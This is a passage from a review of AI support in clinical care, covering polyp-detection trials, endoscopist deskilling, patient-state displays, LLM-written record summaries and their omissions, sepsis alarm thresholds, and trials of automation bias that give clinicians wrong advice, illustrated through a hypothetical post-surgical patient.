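| Measure | Without AI | With detection software |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.78 | 0.98 |
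| Adenomas missed on the first of two examinations | 35.3% | 16.1% |
| Colonoscopies that found advanced growths | 11.5% | 12.7% |

The third row comes from trials in which endoscopists examined each patient twice in succession, so the second examination could reveal what the first had missed. The software cut these misses by more than half.

The benefit for patients is less clear, because many of the extra polyps are tiny. *Comparative Efficacy of Different AI Systems for Polyp Detection by Size* (2026) combined 13 trials that reported polyps by size. AI increased the number of polyps found of 5 mm or less by 0.21 standard deviations, a small effect, but made almost no difference to the number of larger ones. The evidence for tiny polyps was of very low certainty. Soleymanjahi and colleagues likewise found no difference in the number of advanced growths per colonoscopy. Endoscopists using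 AI also remove more harmless polyps, according to Healio's *AI boosts adenoma detection in colonoscopy but increases removal of non-neoplastic polyps* (2023).

Results also vary between trials. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) lists the adenoma detection rates from 48 trials with 38,986 patients. In six of them, the rate was no higher with AI than without it. The combined results still favoured several systems, including one that raised the detection rate by 26%.

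Endoscopists who already find most adenomas may have less to gain from AI. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,356 people at centres with high detection rates. AI significantly increased detection only in an exploratory subgroup of people with a positive stool test. The increase came from tiny adenomas and led to more frequent follow-up.

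Expert panels have reached different conclusions about whether the extra detections justify the extra procedures. The Hospitalist (2025) reports that an American Gastroenterological Association panel made no recommendation for or against detection software, while a BMJ panel recommended against it.

Endoscopists miss some polyps because they don't recognise them on the screen, and others because they never expose that part of the lining, for example behind a fold. Software that draws boxes on the video can correct only the first kind of miss, because even a perfect detector can mark only what the camera shows. Other programs give feedback on how thoroughly the endoscopist is inspecting the bowel. *Computer-aided quality assurance versus standard colonoscopy* (Cold, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reviews trials of these programs separately from those of detection software, which makes sense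 because they address a different error.

Characterisation software has produced smaller gains. It could let endoscopists remove a tiny polyp and discard it without sending it to a laboratory, provided they are confident about what it is. *Computer-aided diagnosis for the resect-and-discard strategy for colorectal polyps* (Hassan, Rizkala and colleagues, 2024) directly compared diagnosis with and without AI, using three studies with 4,086 polyps. Endoscopists were confident about 89.4% of the polyps with AI and 87.8% without it. Of these confident diagnoses, 14.3% were wrong with AI and 16.2% without.

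The reduction in errors was statistically significant, but the evidence was of low certainty and AI did not significantly increase the number of polyps that could go without laboratory testing. Hassan and colleagues concluded that the software brought neither benefit nor harm. *Computer-Assisted Versus Unassisted Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps*, a study of 1,827 tiny polyps in routine practice, also found that AI made no difference to how many adenomas endoscopists correctly identified. The study was not randomised, and the endoscopists had some choice over when to use the software.

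These results fit the division of errors. A detection box can show the endoscopist something they have not noticed, which they can then examine for themselves. Characterisation software classifies a polyp that the endoscopist is already examining. If its classification differs from the endoscopist's, the endoscopist has to decide which to accept, often without any new evidence.

The comparison still favours detection, because characterisation faces a stricter test. A detection trial counts a tiny adenoma as a success even if it would never have become cancer, whereas a characterisation study checks each answer against the laboratory's. AGA's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* describes a trial in which the advantage of detection also disappeared. The patients had Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer, and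 attended expert centres. Detection software did not significantly improve adenoma detection, and characterisation software did no better than the experts.

### Unaided detection after AI

Endoscopists who get used to detection software may become worse at finding polyps without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses data from four Polish centres that introduced the software in late 2021. Because the centres were in a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others, the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

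Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had the software, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

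The study was observational, so other changes at the centres could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Busier endoscopists may have withdrawn the camera faster, but the researchers had no data on withdrawal time. The new patients may also have differed in ways the adjustment did not cover, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients.

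The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The endoscopists also knew when the software was off. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

The results with AI are also hard to interpret. After clinics introduced the software, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with it and 22.4% without it, compared with 28.4% before its introduction. If endoscopists had become less skilled at searching, they might have found fewer adenomas even with the software on. But busier clinics or patients with fewer adenomas would also have reduced detection, both with and without the software.

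Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this pattern could affect the randomised trials too. If using AI makes endoscopists worse at working without it, a trial that compares the same endoscopists with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit. The Polish trial would show a gain of 2.9 percentage points, even though detection was lower than before the software arrived.

Two other studies did not find a loss of skill. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half of them with AI. Detection without AI did not decline, and endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas maintained a high detection rate. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the research team included developers of the software. Three years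 of further experience could also have hidden a loss of skill.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
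|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was that inexperienced endoscopists improved while using AI. Neither group did significantly worse after AI was removed than before they had used it. But some inexperienced endoscopists performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and the whole group had gained months of practice by then.

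Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists still used AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A loss of skill might therefore be temporary. The studies also counted different polyps. The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm, for which AI makes the most difference. In Poland, the overall adenoma detection rate fell but the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change. Both results would fit a loss of skill that mainly affected tiny polyps, although Okumura and colleagues counted adenomas of all sizes and found no decline.

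### Whether early-stage aids are safe

Laboratory research on automation suggests that help with finding and analysing information may do less harm than help with deciding. The Polish study could not test that comparison, because it included no software that made decisions. However, its endoscopists may have become worse at finding polyps even though they kept full control over which ones to remove. This suggests that leaving every decision to the clinician may not be enough to make a perception aid safe.

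A plausible explanation is that searching is a skill that needs practice, and detection software takes over part of it. In a letter about the Polish study, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment in which endoscopists using AI moved their eyes a shorter distance and mistook normal lining for polyps more often. Levartovsky and Kopylov infer that endoscopists wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. Eye movements alone cannot establish this, since a shorter path could also mean a more efficient search.

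van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish paper, offer a less worrying interpretation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and can give more attention to others. An endoscopist might spend less effort watching for polyps and more on exposing the whole lining. van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills that people need when the software is missing or wrong.

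In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real. The conflicting results give hospitals a reason to monitor users of detection software, but not to withdraw it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the software off. The Polish centres could make the comparison only because their trial already included days without AI. A hospital that ran the software every day would have no record of how well its endoscopists could search without it.

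## Support for comprehension: working out the patient's state and its likely course

If the radiologist notices and reports the gas beside the join in Mrs Hale's bowel, the doctor must then combine that finding with her vital signs, raised lactate and worsening pain. These facts are spread across a scan report, an observation chart, a laboratory system and a nurse's memory, and none of them identifies the illness on its own. Software for comprehension can arrange the facts to show the doctor how they fit together, or it can produce an interpretation for the doctor to accept or reject.

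### How findings become an account of one patient

Clinicians start by grouping related findings. Mrs Hale's fast pulse, falling blood pressure and raised lactate together suggest a single problem, too little blood reaching her tissues. The doctor then relates the group to known patterns, such as the illness scripts for a leak and a bleed. Each script includes findings that nobody has looked for yet, such as a falling blood count if Mrs Hale is bleeding, so the doctor can see what information is missing. The scripts also let the doctor project how Mrs Hale's condition will change over the next few hours.

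These steps rarely produce a single answer. Feller and colleagues point out that a clinician facing a complex case forms several mental pictures of the patient, some contradictory, and that each may call for a different action. The gas could come from a leak or be left over from the operation. The doctor has to keep both possibilities in mind and revise them as results arrive, but may stop doing so after fixing on one.

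The cognitive scientist Vimla Patel and colleagues studied how this ability changes with expertise. They asked clinicians and students to summarise or explain written cases, and broke the answers into their separate ideas, called propositions. They could then map which findings each person had connected and in which direction.

Novices often remembered more of a case than experts did, but much of what they remembered was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Experts kept the relevant findings and combined them into intermediate concepts. Heart failure, for example, accounts for a cluster of symptoms and narrows the search for a cause, though it doesn't explain what damaged the heart. "Sepsis, probably from the abdomen" would likewise account for Mrs Hale's symptoms and narrow her doctor's search.

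In one of these studies, Patel and Guy Groen asked cardiologists to explain a difficult case. Those who diagnosed it correctly reasoned forward from the findings to the disease. Those who got it wrong or partly wrong tended to start from a hypothesis and work backward to account for the findings. But people reason forward when they recognise a case, so the direction may be a result of knowing the answer, and the study does not show that doctors should avoid reasoning backward. Forward reasoning also has no built-in check, which makes it risky for a doctor who lacks the relevant knowledge.

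Hospital records usually group information by source, with separate screens for laboratory results, scans and notes, whereas experts group it by clinical problem. Less experienced doctors might understand a case better if the screen also grouped information by problem.

### Errors of awareness in 200 incidents

Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016), in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care*, examined 200 consecutive eligible reports to find where clinicians' understanding fails. The reports came from a German system that lets staff describe mishaps and near misses anonymously. Two experts identified the critical action in each report, such as giving the wrong drug, and judged whether faulty awareness had led to it. If so, they assigned the error to one of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

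They found awareness errors in 163 reports, or 81.5%.

| Level | Share of all 200 reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 38.0% | Staff moved a patient without a monitor and found a systolic blood pressure of 60 on arrival |
| Comprehension | 31.5% | An anaesthetist assumed that a syringe contained a strong painkiller, but it held only saline |
| Projection | 12.0% | A patient had a scar from an old opening in the windpipe, but the anaesthetist did not anticipate difficulty inserting a breathing tube |

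Perception has the largest share in the table. But the four-stage scheme includes projection in comprehension, and the comprehension and projection rows add up to 43.5%.

The coding rule also increases the share of errors classed as perception, because when errors at several levels were connected, the experts recorded only the one at the lowest level. If nobody attached an oxygen sensor and the anaesthetist then failed to realise that the patient was short of oxygen, the experts recorded only a perception error.

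The experts found the levels hard to tell apart. They agreed in 90% of cases on whether an awareness error had occurred, but in only 66.9% on its level (a kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). For example, an anaesthetist might miss a fall in blood pressure because the patient has no arterial line, a tube that measures pressure continuously. The missing information suggests an error of perception, but the anaesthetist may have left out the line because they did not understand how sick the patient was.

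Pilots' errors follow a different pattern. Schulz and colleagues cite an analysis of 143 aviation incidents in which 76.3% of the awareness errors were failures of perception and only 20.3% were failures of comprehension. They suggest that training is less uniform in medicine, and note that a pilot always has an altimeter, whereas an anaesthetist must decide which measurements a patient needs.

The percentages describe the incidents people chose to report, not everything that goes wrong in hospitals. The reports were short and anonymous, and staff tend not to submit severe complications that could lead to lawsuits. Still, in many of these incidents the necessary information was available and somebody misinterpreted it, which gives designers a reason to do more than improve alarms and make readings clearer.

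### Displays that combine readings

An ordinary intensive care monitor shows numbers and waveforms, and the nurse has to compare each with its normal range. Researchers at University Hospital Zurich instead developed an animated drawing of the patient. The figure's skin turns purple when blood oxygen is low, heat waves surround it during a fever, and it pulsates faster as the heart rate rises. The drawing also shows tubes and lines where they enter the body.

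*Avatar-based patient monitoring improves information transfer, diagnostic confidence and reduces perceived workload* (Bergauer, Braun and colleagues, 2023) compared this avatar with a conventional monitor. Twenty-five nurses and 25 doctors viewed five patients in both formats, for 15 seconds at a time, and then answered questions about 22 items. They got an average of 14.1 right with the avatar and 11.3 with the monitor. They also felt more confident and rated their workload lower with the avatar.

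For vital signs alone, the avatar increased correct answers by only about 10%, so most of the improvement must have come from the tubes and lines. The experiment tested what people could remember after a brief look, which is closer to perception than to understanding. The team that invented the avatar also ran the experiment.

Researchers had already tested an earlier version of the avatar in a randomised simulation that came closer to measuring comprehension. In it, 52 anaesthesia teams managed ten-minute emergencies with the conventional monitor, the avatar or both side by side. Among teams that had not yet named the correct cause of the emergency, those using only the avatar were 78% more likely to do so at any given moment (hazard ratio 1.78). But the avatar did not clearly speed up the critical tasks (hazard ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.15), and the teams found the avatar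 less usable than the conventional monitor, with which they had far more experience.

An avatar also involves a little interpretation, because somebody has to decide in advance which values count as too high or too low. Mrs Hale's systolic pressure is 104, which might be normal for a fit young woman but is a serious fall if Mrs Hale's is usually 160. An avatar that looks healthy at 104 would hide that fall. Showing the numbers beside the avatar reduces this risk.

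Grouping information in written records by clinical problem has shown some promise. Researchers built a screen that picked out phrases from psychiatric notes and sorted them under psychosis, mood, substance abuse and dangerousness, the kind of intermediate concepts that experts use. They tested it with 16 psychiatry residents on two cases. In the more complex case, residents who used the screen remembered more detail and diagnosed more accurately. They also paid attention to signs of danger that non-experts had overlooked in earlier research. Two cases are too few to show how well this would work on a ward.

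Evidence from working hospitals is plentiful but weak. *Clinical and economic impact of digital dashboards on hospital inpatient care* (2025) covers 70 studies of dashboards, which are screens that bring data together, but only six were randomised. Most compared results before and after a hospital introduced a dashboard, so other changes at the hospital could have affected the outcome. Many of the dashboards also had purposes unrelated to understanding one patient, such as managing beds or spending.

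### Measurements computed from raw data

Software can also calculate values that no sensor measures directly, such as the shock index, which is the pulse divided by the systolic blood pressure. A rise in the index can reveal a failing circulation while both readings still look tolerable. Mrs Hale's pulse was 94 at ten o'clock. If her systolic pressure was then 128, her index was 0.73. By two o'clock her pulse was 112 and her systolic pressure was 104, which gives an index of 1.08. The index had risen by almost half when her pulse had risen by only a fifth.

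More elaborate programs apply the same principle to images. They might outline the heart on an ultrasound video and calculate how much blood it pumps with each beat. Such a number is easier to check than most other help with comprehension, because a specialist can measure the same thing independently.

An accurate calculation can still mislead a doctor who does not know what else affects the result. Beta blockers, which many people take for high blood pressure, slow the heart, so a patient taking one may have a reassuring shock index despite losing blood. To interpret the index, the doctor needs to know which drugs the patient is actually taking, and hospitals often struggle to establish this.

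### One task in three parts: checking a patient's medicines

Medication reconciliation means comparing a patient's medicine lists and resolving the differences, usually when the patient enters or leaves hospital. Suppose Mrs Hale's family doctor prescribed a beta blocker that is not on her hospital drug chart.

Staff first gather the information from the family doctor's list, the pharmacy, the hospital notes and Mrs Hale herself. They then compare the lists and see that the beta blocker appears on one but not another. Finally, they find out whether a surgeon stopped the drug deliberately or somebody forgot it, and decide whether to restart it. The comparison could change how the doctor understands the night's events. Stopping a beta blocker suddenly can make the heart race, which might partly explain Mrs Hale's pulse of 112, but not her fever.

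Tabja Bortesi, Becerra and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, reviewed 94 studies of AI for this task. They matched its steps to three of the functions in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's model: gathering to acquiring information, comparing to analysing it, and resolving to selecting a decision.

| Part of the task | Studies that automated some of it (of 94) |
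|---|---|
| Gathering the medication history | 94 |
| Comparing lists to find discrepancies | 2 |
| Resolving discrepancies | 0 |

Most of the 94 studies extracted drug names and doses from clinical notes, and about a fifth worked with images, such as photographs of pills. Two studies compared medication lists. In one, the software checked medicines in the notes against discharge prescriptions. In the other, the software retrieved a list, patients confirmed or corrected it, and the software flagged the differences. Only one of the 94 studies went beyond developing a model and tested whether people could use the tool.

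The imbalance is partly due to the data researchers had. Nearly two-thirds of the studies used public datasets, several of which came from competitions to extract information from notes. Resolving a discrepancy requires knowing why someone changed a drug, and records seldom include the reason. Only nine of the 72 studies that used free text even tried to identify changes such as a stopped drug or a new dose.

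The table exaggerates the gap somewhat. Tabja Bortesi and colleagues left out programs that used only fixed rules, and an earlier review found that about half of electronic reconciliation tools already detected discrepancies automatically. Gathering also involves some analysis, because sources may conflict. The literature search ended in June 2024, so it missed much of the work on large language models, which can read several lists and describe the differences in a paragraph.

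### Summaries of the record

Language models can now read a patient's notes and write an account of the case. This comes closer to automating comprehension than a display does, because the model selects and connects the facts.

Clinicians can find information faster with a program that answers questions about a patient's record and links each claim to its source. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026) tested one such program. Twenty participants from seven specialties worked through 200 realistic cases, using either Scout or the record alone. Scout cut the time per task by 37.6%. Experts who did not know which method a participant had used found work done with Scout no less accurate or complete by the trial's standard.

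Ready-made summaries have saved less time. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a ten-week pilot in which 11 doctors received draft summaries for their patients every morning. The doctors thought they were saving more than ten minutes a summary, but computer logs showed a saving of three minutes at most. They did report less burnout, perhaps because correcting a draft felt easier than writing one. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2025), doctors who had summaries did not answer questions about patients significantly faster. Some ignored the summaries altogether after noticing minor errors.

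Omissions are the more serious problem with the summaries. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) analysed ten doctors' comments on 147 AI summaries. The doctors mentioned missing information 46 times and wrong or invented information five times. In the Stanford pilot, doctors who reviewed 100 summaries reported omissions in 25% and hallucinations in 2%.

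Kahl and colleagues tested a tool that used the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The tool could process only a few notes at once, so some facts never reached the model. The tool also omitted facts from notes it had processed, including one patient's assessment for a kidney transplant.

Later models still omit clinically meaningful information from summaries. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarise 25 hospital stays and asked two clinicians to review possible omissions. Both clinicians confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 of the 25 summaries.

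Omissions are harder to catch than hallucinations because the reader has no sentence to check. A link to the source, as in Scout, lets a doctor verify what is in the summary but doesn't show what is missing. To find an omission, someone has to read the whole record, decide which facts matter, and check whether the summary includes them.

OmitEHR, a system built by Lin and colleagues, automates this search. They trained a model on 3,500 hospital stays to predict which sentences in the notes a clinician would have reflected in a summary. For a new patient, the model selects the 100 sentences with the highest predicted probability. A language model then checks whether the AI-written summary covers each one, and the system flags those that are missing. The process takes less than 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents.

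The two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each summary, 250 in all. Of these, 141 were meaningful omissions according to at least one clinician, but only 71 according to both. The clinicians did not know the patients, and the AI-written explanation shown with each candidate may have swayed them. Even so, the disagreement suggests that there is no single correct list of facts that a summary should contain. The system can also miss important omissions. In a separate test, its top 100 sentences included on average only about half of the sentences that were relevant according to the researchers' labels. And because it learned from old summaries, it may overlook whatever clinicians left out of them.

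Doctors' own summaries are also imperfect. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026), clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which ones the AI had written. They rated the AI summaries less complete, similarly correct and more concise. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the AI ones. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025) reports a result that favours the AI. Doctors revising accounts of 100 hospital stays to meet a quality standard changed an average of 31.5% of the AI-written text and 44.8% of the text by other doctors.

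### How a misleading summary affects later stages

In one case from the Stanford pilot, a summary could mislead because of what it omitted. It correctly stated that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but did not mention that the patient had already completed nine days of treatment, or that the oral drug was meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A family doctor could easily conclude that the original infection still needed treatment. One doctor rated the summary as likely to cause moderate harm, although independent reviewers later decided that it posed no risk.

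Suppose Mrs Hale's doctor suspected bleeding at first and wrote that in the notes. At eight in the morning, a new team reads an AI summary: "Third day after bowel surgery. Fast pulse and low blood pressure overnight, suspected bleed." Everything in the summary comes from the record, but it leaves out the fever and the gas on the scan.

The team suspects bleeding, so it checks the wound and orders a blood count, but nobody asks about fever. The count comes back slightly low, as it often does after surgery, and this seems to support the suspicion. The team decides on a transfusion instead of antibiotics and does not call the surgeon. A nurse then gives the transfusion correctly. The staff have worked carefully at every stage, but they have misunderstood what is wrong with the patient.

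A program that recommends treatment from the summary would base its recommendation on the suspected bleed, just as an alarm would use a wrongly recorded breathing rate. If the recommendation matched the team's view, it might look like independent confirmation. Designers should therefore avoid making one AI summary the only input to later tools.

### Risk scores and the patient's direction of travel

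Many programs leave out the narrative and reduce the record to a number, such as the chance that a patient has sepsis or will need intensive care. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) argues that such predictions often fit clinical work badly, with sepsis as its main example.

Their central objection is that many models divide a continuous illness into separate moments and make a new prediction at each one using only the readings from that moment. Suppose Mrs Hale has a neighbour with the same vital signs at two o'clock, and so the same NEWS2 score of 7. At ten o'clock his score was 10 and hers was 1. A model that uses only the two o'clock readings has to give them the same risk, even though she may soon need intensive care and he is recovering and may be nearly ready to leave it.

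More training data would not solve this. If the training set contains equal numbers of people like Mrs Hale and her neighbour, such a model can at best learn their average risk, which is wrong for both. It needs different inputs, such as the change in score over four hours, which would separate the two patients because Mrs Hale's score rose by 6 and her neighbour's fell by 3.

Trends can be hard to interpret. Nurses take readings more often when they are worried about a patient, so the number of readings partly reflects their concern. Treatment also alters the trend. A patient who needs repeated doses of fluid to keep their blood pressure steady is in more danger than one whose pressure is steady without them, and a model has to include the fluid doses to distinguish the two.

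Sokol and colleagues also question what sepsis models learn to predict. Under the current criteria for children, sepsis requires suspected or confirmed infection together with signs of failing organs. In practice, researchers take "suspected" to mean that a doctor ordered a test for microbes. Doctors order these tests too often, so a model trained on such records learns doctors' testing habits as well as signs of disease. It could then score well in evaluations by recognising patients whom doctors already suspect of having an infection, even though doctors least need help with those patients.

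Another common mistake is to let a model use test results before they were available, which makes it look better in testing than it would be on a ward. Hospital databases may record a blood test under the time staff took the sample. If staff take Mrs Hale's blood at 2.10 and the laboratory reports her lactate at 2.50, a careless researcher might let the model use the result 40 minutes early.

Sokol and colleagues would prefer models that predict the course of an illness, such as how many days until a patient needs critical care. This suits the way doctors think about patients, but it is an argument about design, and they present no trial showing that such models improve care. These forecasts are also harder to test, because a good doctor who reads one will try to prevent it from coming true.

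### When an interpretation becomes a decision

A sepsis score is meant only to interpret the patient's condition, but its effect in practice depends on the rules for using it. When a score triggers alarms, a common problem is that most of them are false, even if the program detects most cases of sepsis. Suppose a program monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 50 develop sepsis. It flags 40 of these patients and 95 of the other 950. The program recognises 80% of sepsis cases and correctly clears 90% of the other patients, but only 40 of its 135 alarms, about 30%, are correct.

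If each alarm at one hospital brings a doctor to the bedside, the 95 false alarms take up time and attention. If another hospital's policy requires antibiotics after every alarm, 95 people get drugs they do not need. The same software is equally accurate in both hospitals, but in the second its alarms in effect determine the treatment.

Setting the alarm's threshold then becomes a treatment decision too. Let *p* be the chance that a patient has sepsis, *B* the benefit of treating someone who has it, and *H* the harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment does more good than harm on average when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *H* / (*H* + *B*). If the benefit is nine times the harm, doctors should treat at any probability above 10%, but if it is only three times the harm, the threshold rises to 25%.

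A manufacturer may have chosen the alarm's threshold for a reason other than deciding whom to treat, such as limiting the number of alarms. Once the hospital bases treatment on the alarm, it is using the same ratio of benefit to harm for every patient, although an unnecessary antibiotic is far more dangerous for some patients than for others.

Even where no policy requires it, a doctor may treat every alarm as an instruction rather than an interpretation if they have six other patients to see or expect criticism for ignoring it. An alarm can also affect the data used to judge its accuracy. If it prompts a doctor to order blood cultures, the order may count in the records as suspected infection. A patient with failing organs would then meet the definition of sepsis even if the cultures found nothing, and the hospital could record the alarm as correct.

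The NICE guideline avoids part of this problem because it calls for antibiotics within an hour only when infection is suspected and the NEWS2 score is high. Mrs Hale's doctor must therefore still judge whether infection, bleeding or a clot best explains her readings. But if a hospital treats a sepsis alarm as suspicion of infection, software supplies both the suspicion and the score, and the hour can start before any clinician has considered what is wrong with her.

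## Support for decisions: recommendations, criticism and evidence

By three in the morning, Mrs Hale's doctor thinks a leak is the most likely explanation. The doctor still has to decide which antibiotic and how much fluid to give, and whether to wake the surgeon. Software can help with these choices by recommending an action, criticising the doctor's plan or presenting relevant evidence.

A decision support system can recommend an answer, such as a particular antibiotic. The doctor then only has to accept or reject it, which is quick, but one who is tired or unsure may accept a bad recommendation.

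The software can also criticise the doctor's own plan. If the doctor orders piperacillin–tazobactam, it warns that Mrs Hale is allergic to penicillin. This kind of support requires the doctor to make a plan first and then be willing to change it. It fails when the doctor ignores good criticism or accepts bad criticism, or when the software does not criticise a bad plan and the doctor takes that as approval.

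The software can instead supply evidence for and against several answers, for example by showing how similar patients fared with small and large amounts of fluid. This leaves the most work to the doctor, who has to weigh the evidence in the middle of the night. The software may also leave out the best option or make weak evidence look strong.

### Trials with wrong recommendations

Researchers can measure automation bias by giving clinicians wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were right for the first 10, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

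| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the gap between the columns combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. Some errors may have been harmless, since neighbouring BI-RADS categories can lead to the same care. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the radiologists were responding to a simulated product.

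Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans. On some scans, the AI had marked harmless variations in the blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without the marks and 23.3% with them. For moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study may have missed a small effect on very experienced readers.

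Wrong advice also affects diagnoses based on more than an image. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients who were struggling to breathe. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, test results and chest X-rays, and the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points when they saw predictions from an ordinary AI model, and fell by 11.3 points when the predictions came from a deliberately biased model. On these figures, the AI would lower accuracy overall if more than about one in five predictions came from the biased model.

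Training clinicians to use AI critically does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the model's original recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

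Physicians who received the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained errors. The difference was 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the course reduced the harm from the errors.

It is harder to tell how often this happens in ordinary work, where nobody plants the errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a live trial of a chatbot that prepared information for specialists. A computer did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had this help from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors were not copying the AI's assessments wholesale, but such a test might miss a few serious mistakes among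 many ordinary consultations.

### Explanations and reliability warnings

Designers often add explanations to recommendations so that users can see when the reasoning is poor. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by showing some clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations for the biased models pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

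Clinicians who saw these explanations still lost 9.1 points of accuracy, compared with 11.3 for those who saw only the biased predictions. The difference was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval ran from a 2.7-point worsening to a 7.2-point improvement. One possible reason the explanations did not clearly help is that a highlighted area shows which part of the image influenced the model but not how. A clinician who sees a highlighted bone has to work out that the model is using bone density as a sign of age, and that age is a bad reason to diagnose pneumonia.

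Explanations also add little when the advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a visual explanation. The increase from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

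A direct warning about reliability may work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. All the physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six written cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests, along with a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The researchers calculated the score by averaging ratings from three language models of different families.

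Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The models' ratings show a doctor which recommendations to check, whereas a doctor given an explanation still has to notice that something is wrong. But the researchers had added the errors themselves, and these may have been easier for the rating models to detect than the mistakes that language models tend to share. If all three models made the same mistake about bowel leaks, Mrs Hale's doctor would see a green light beside the wrong advice.

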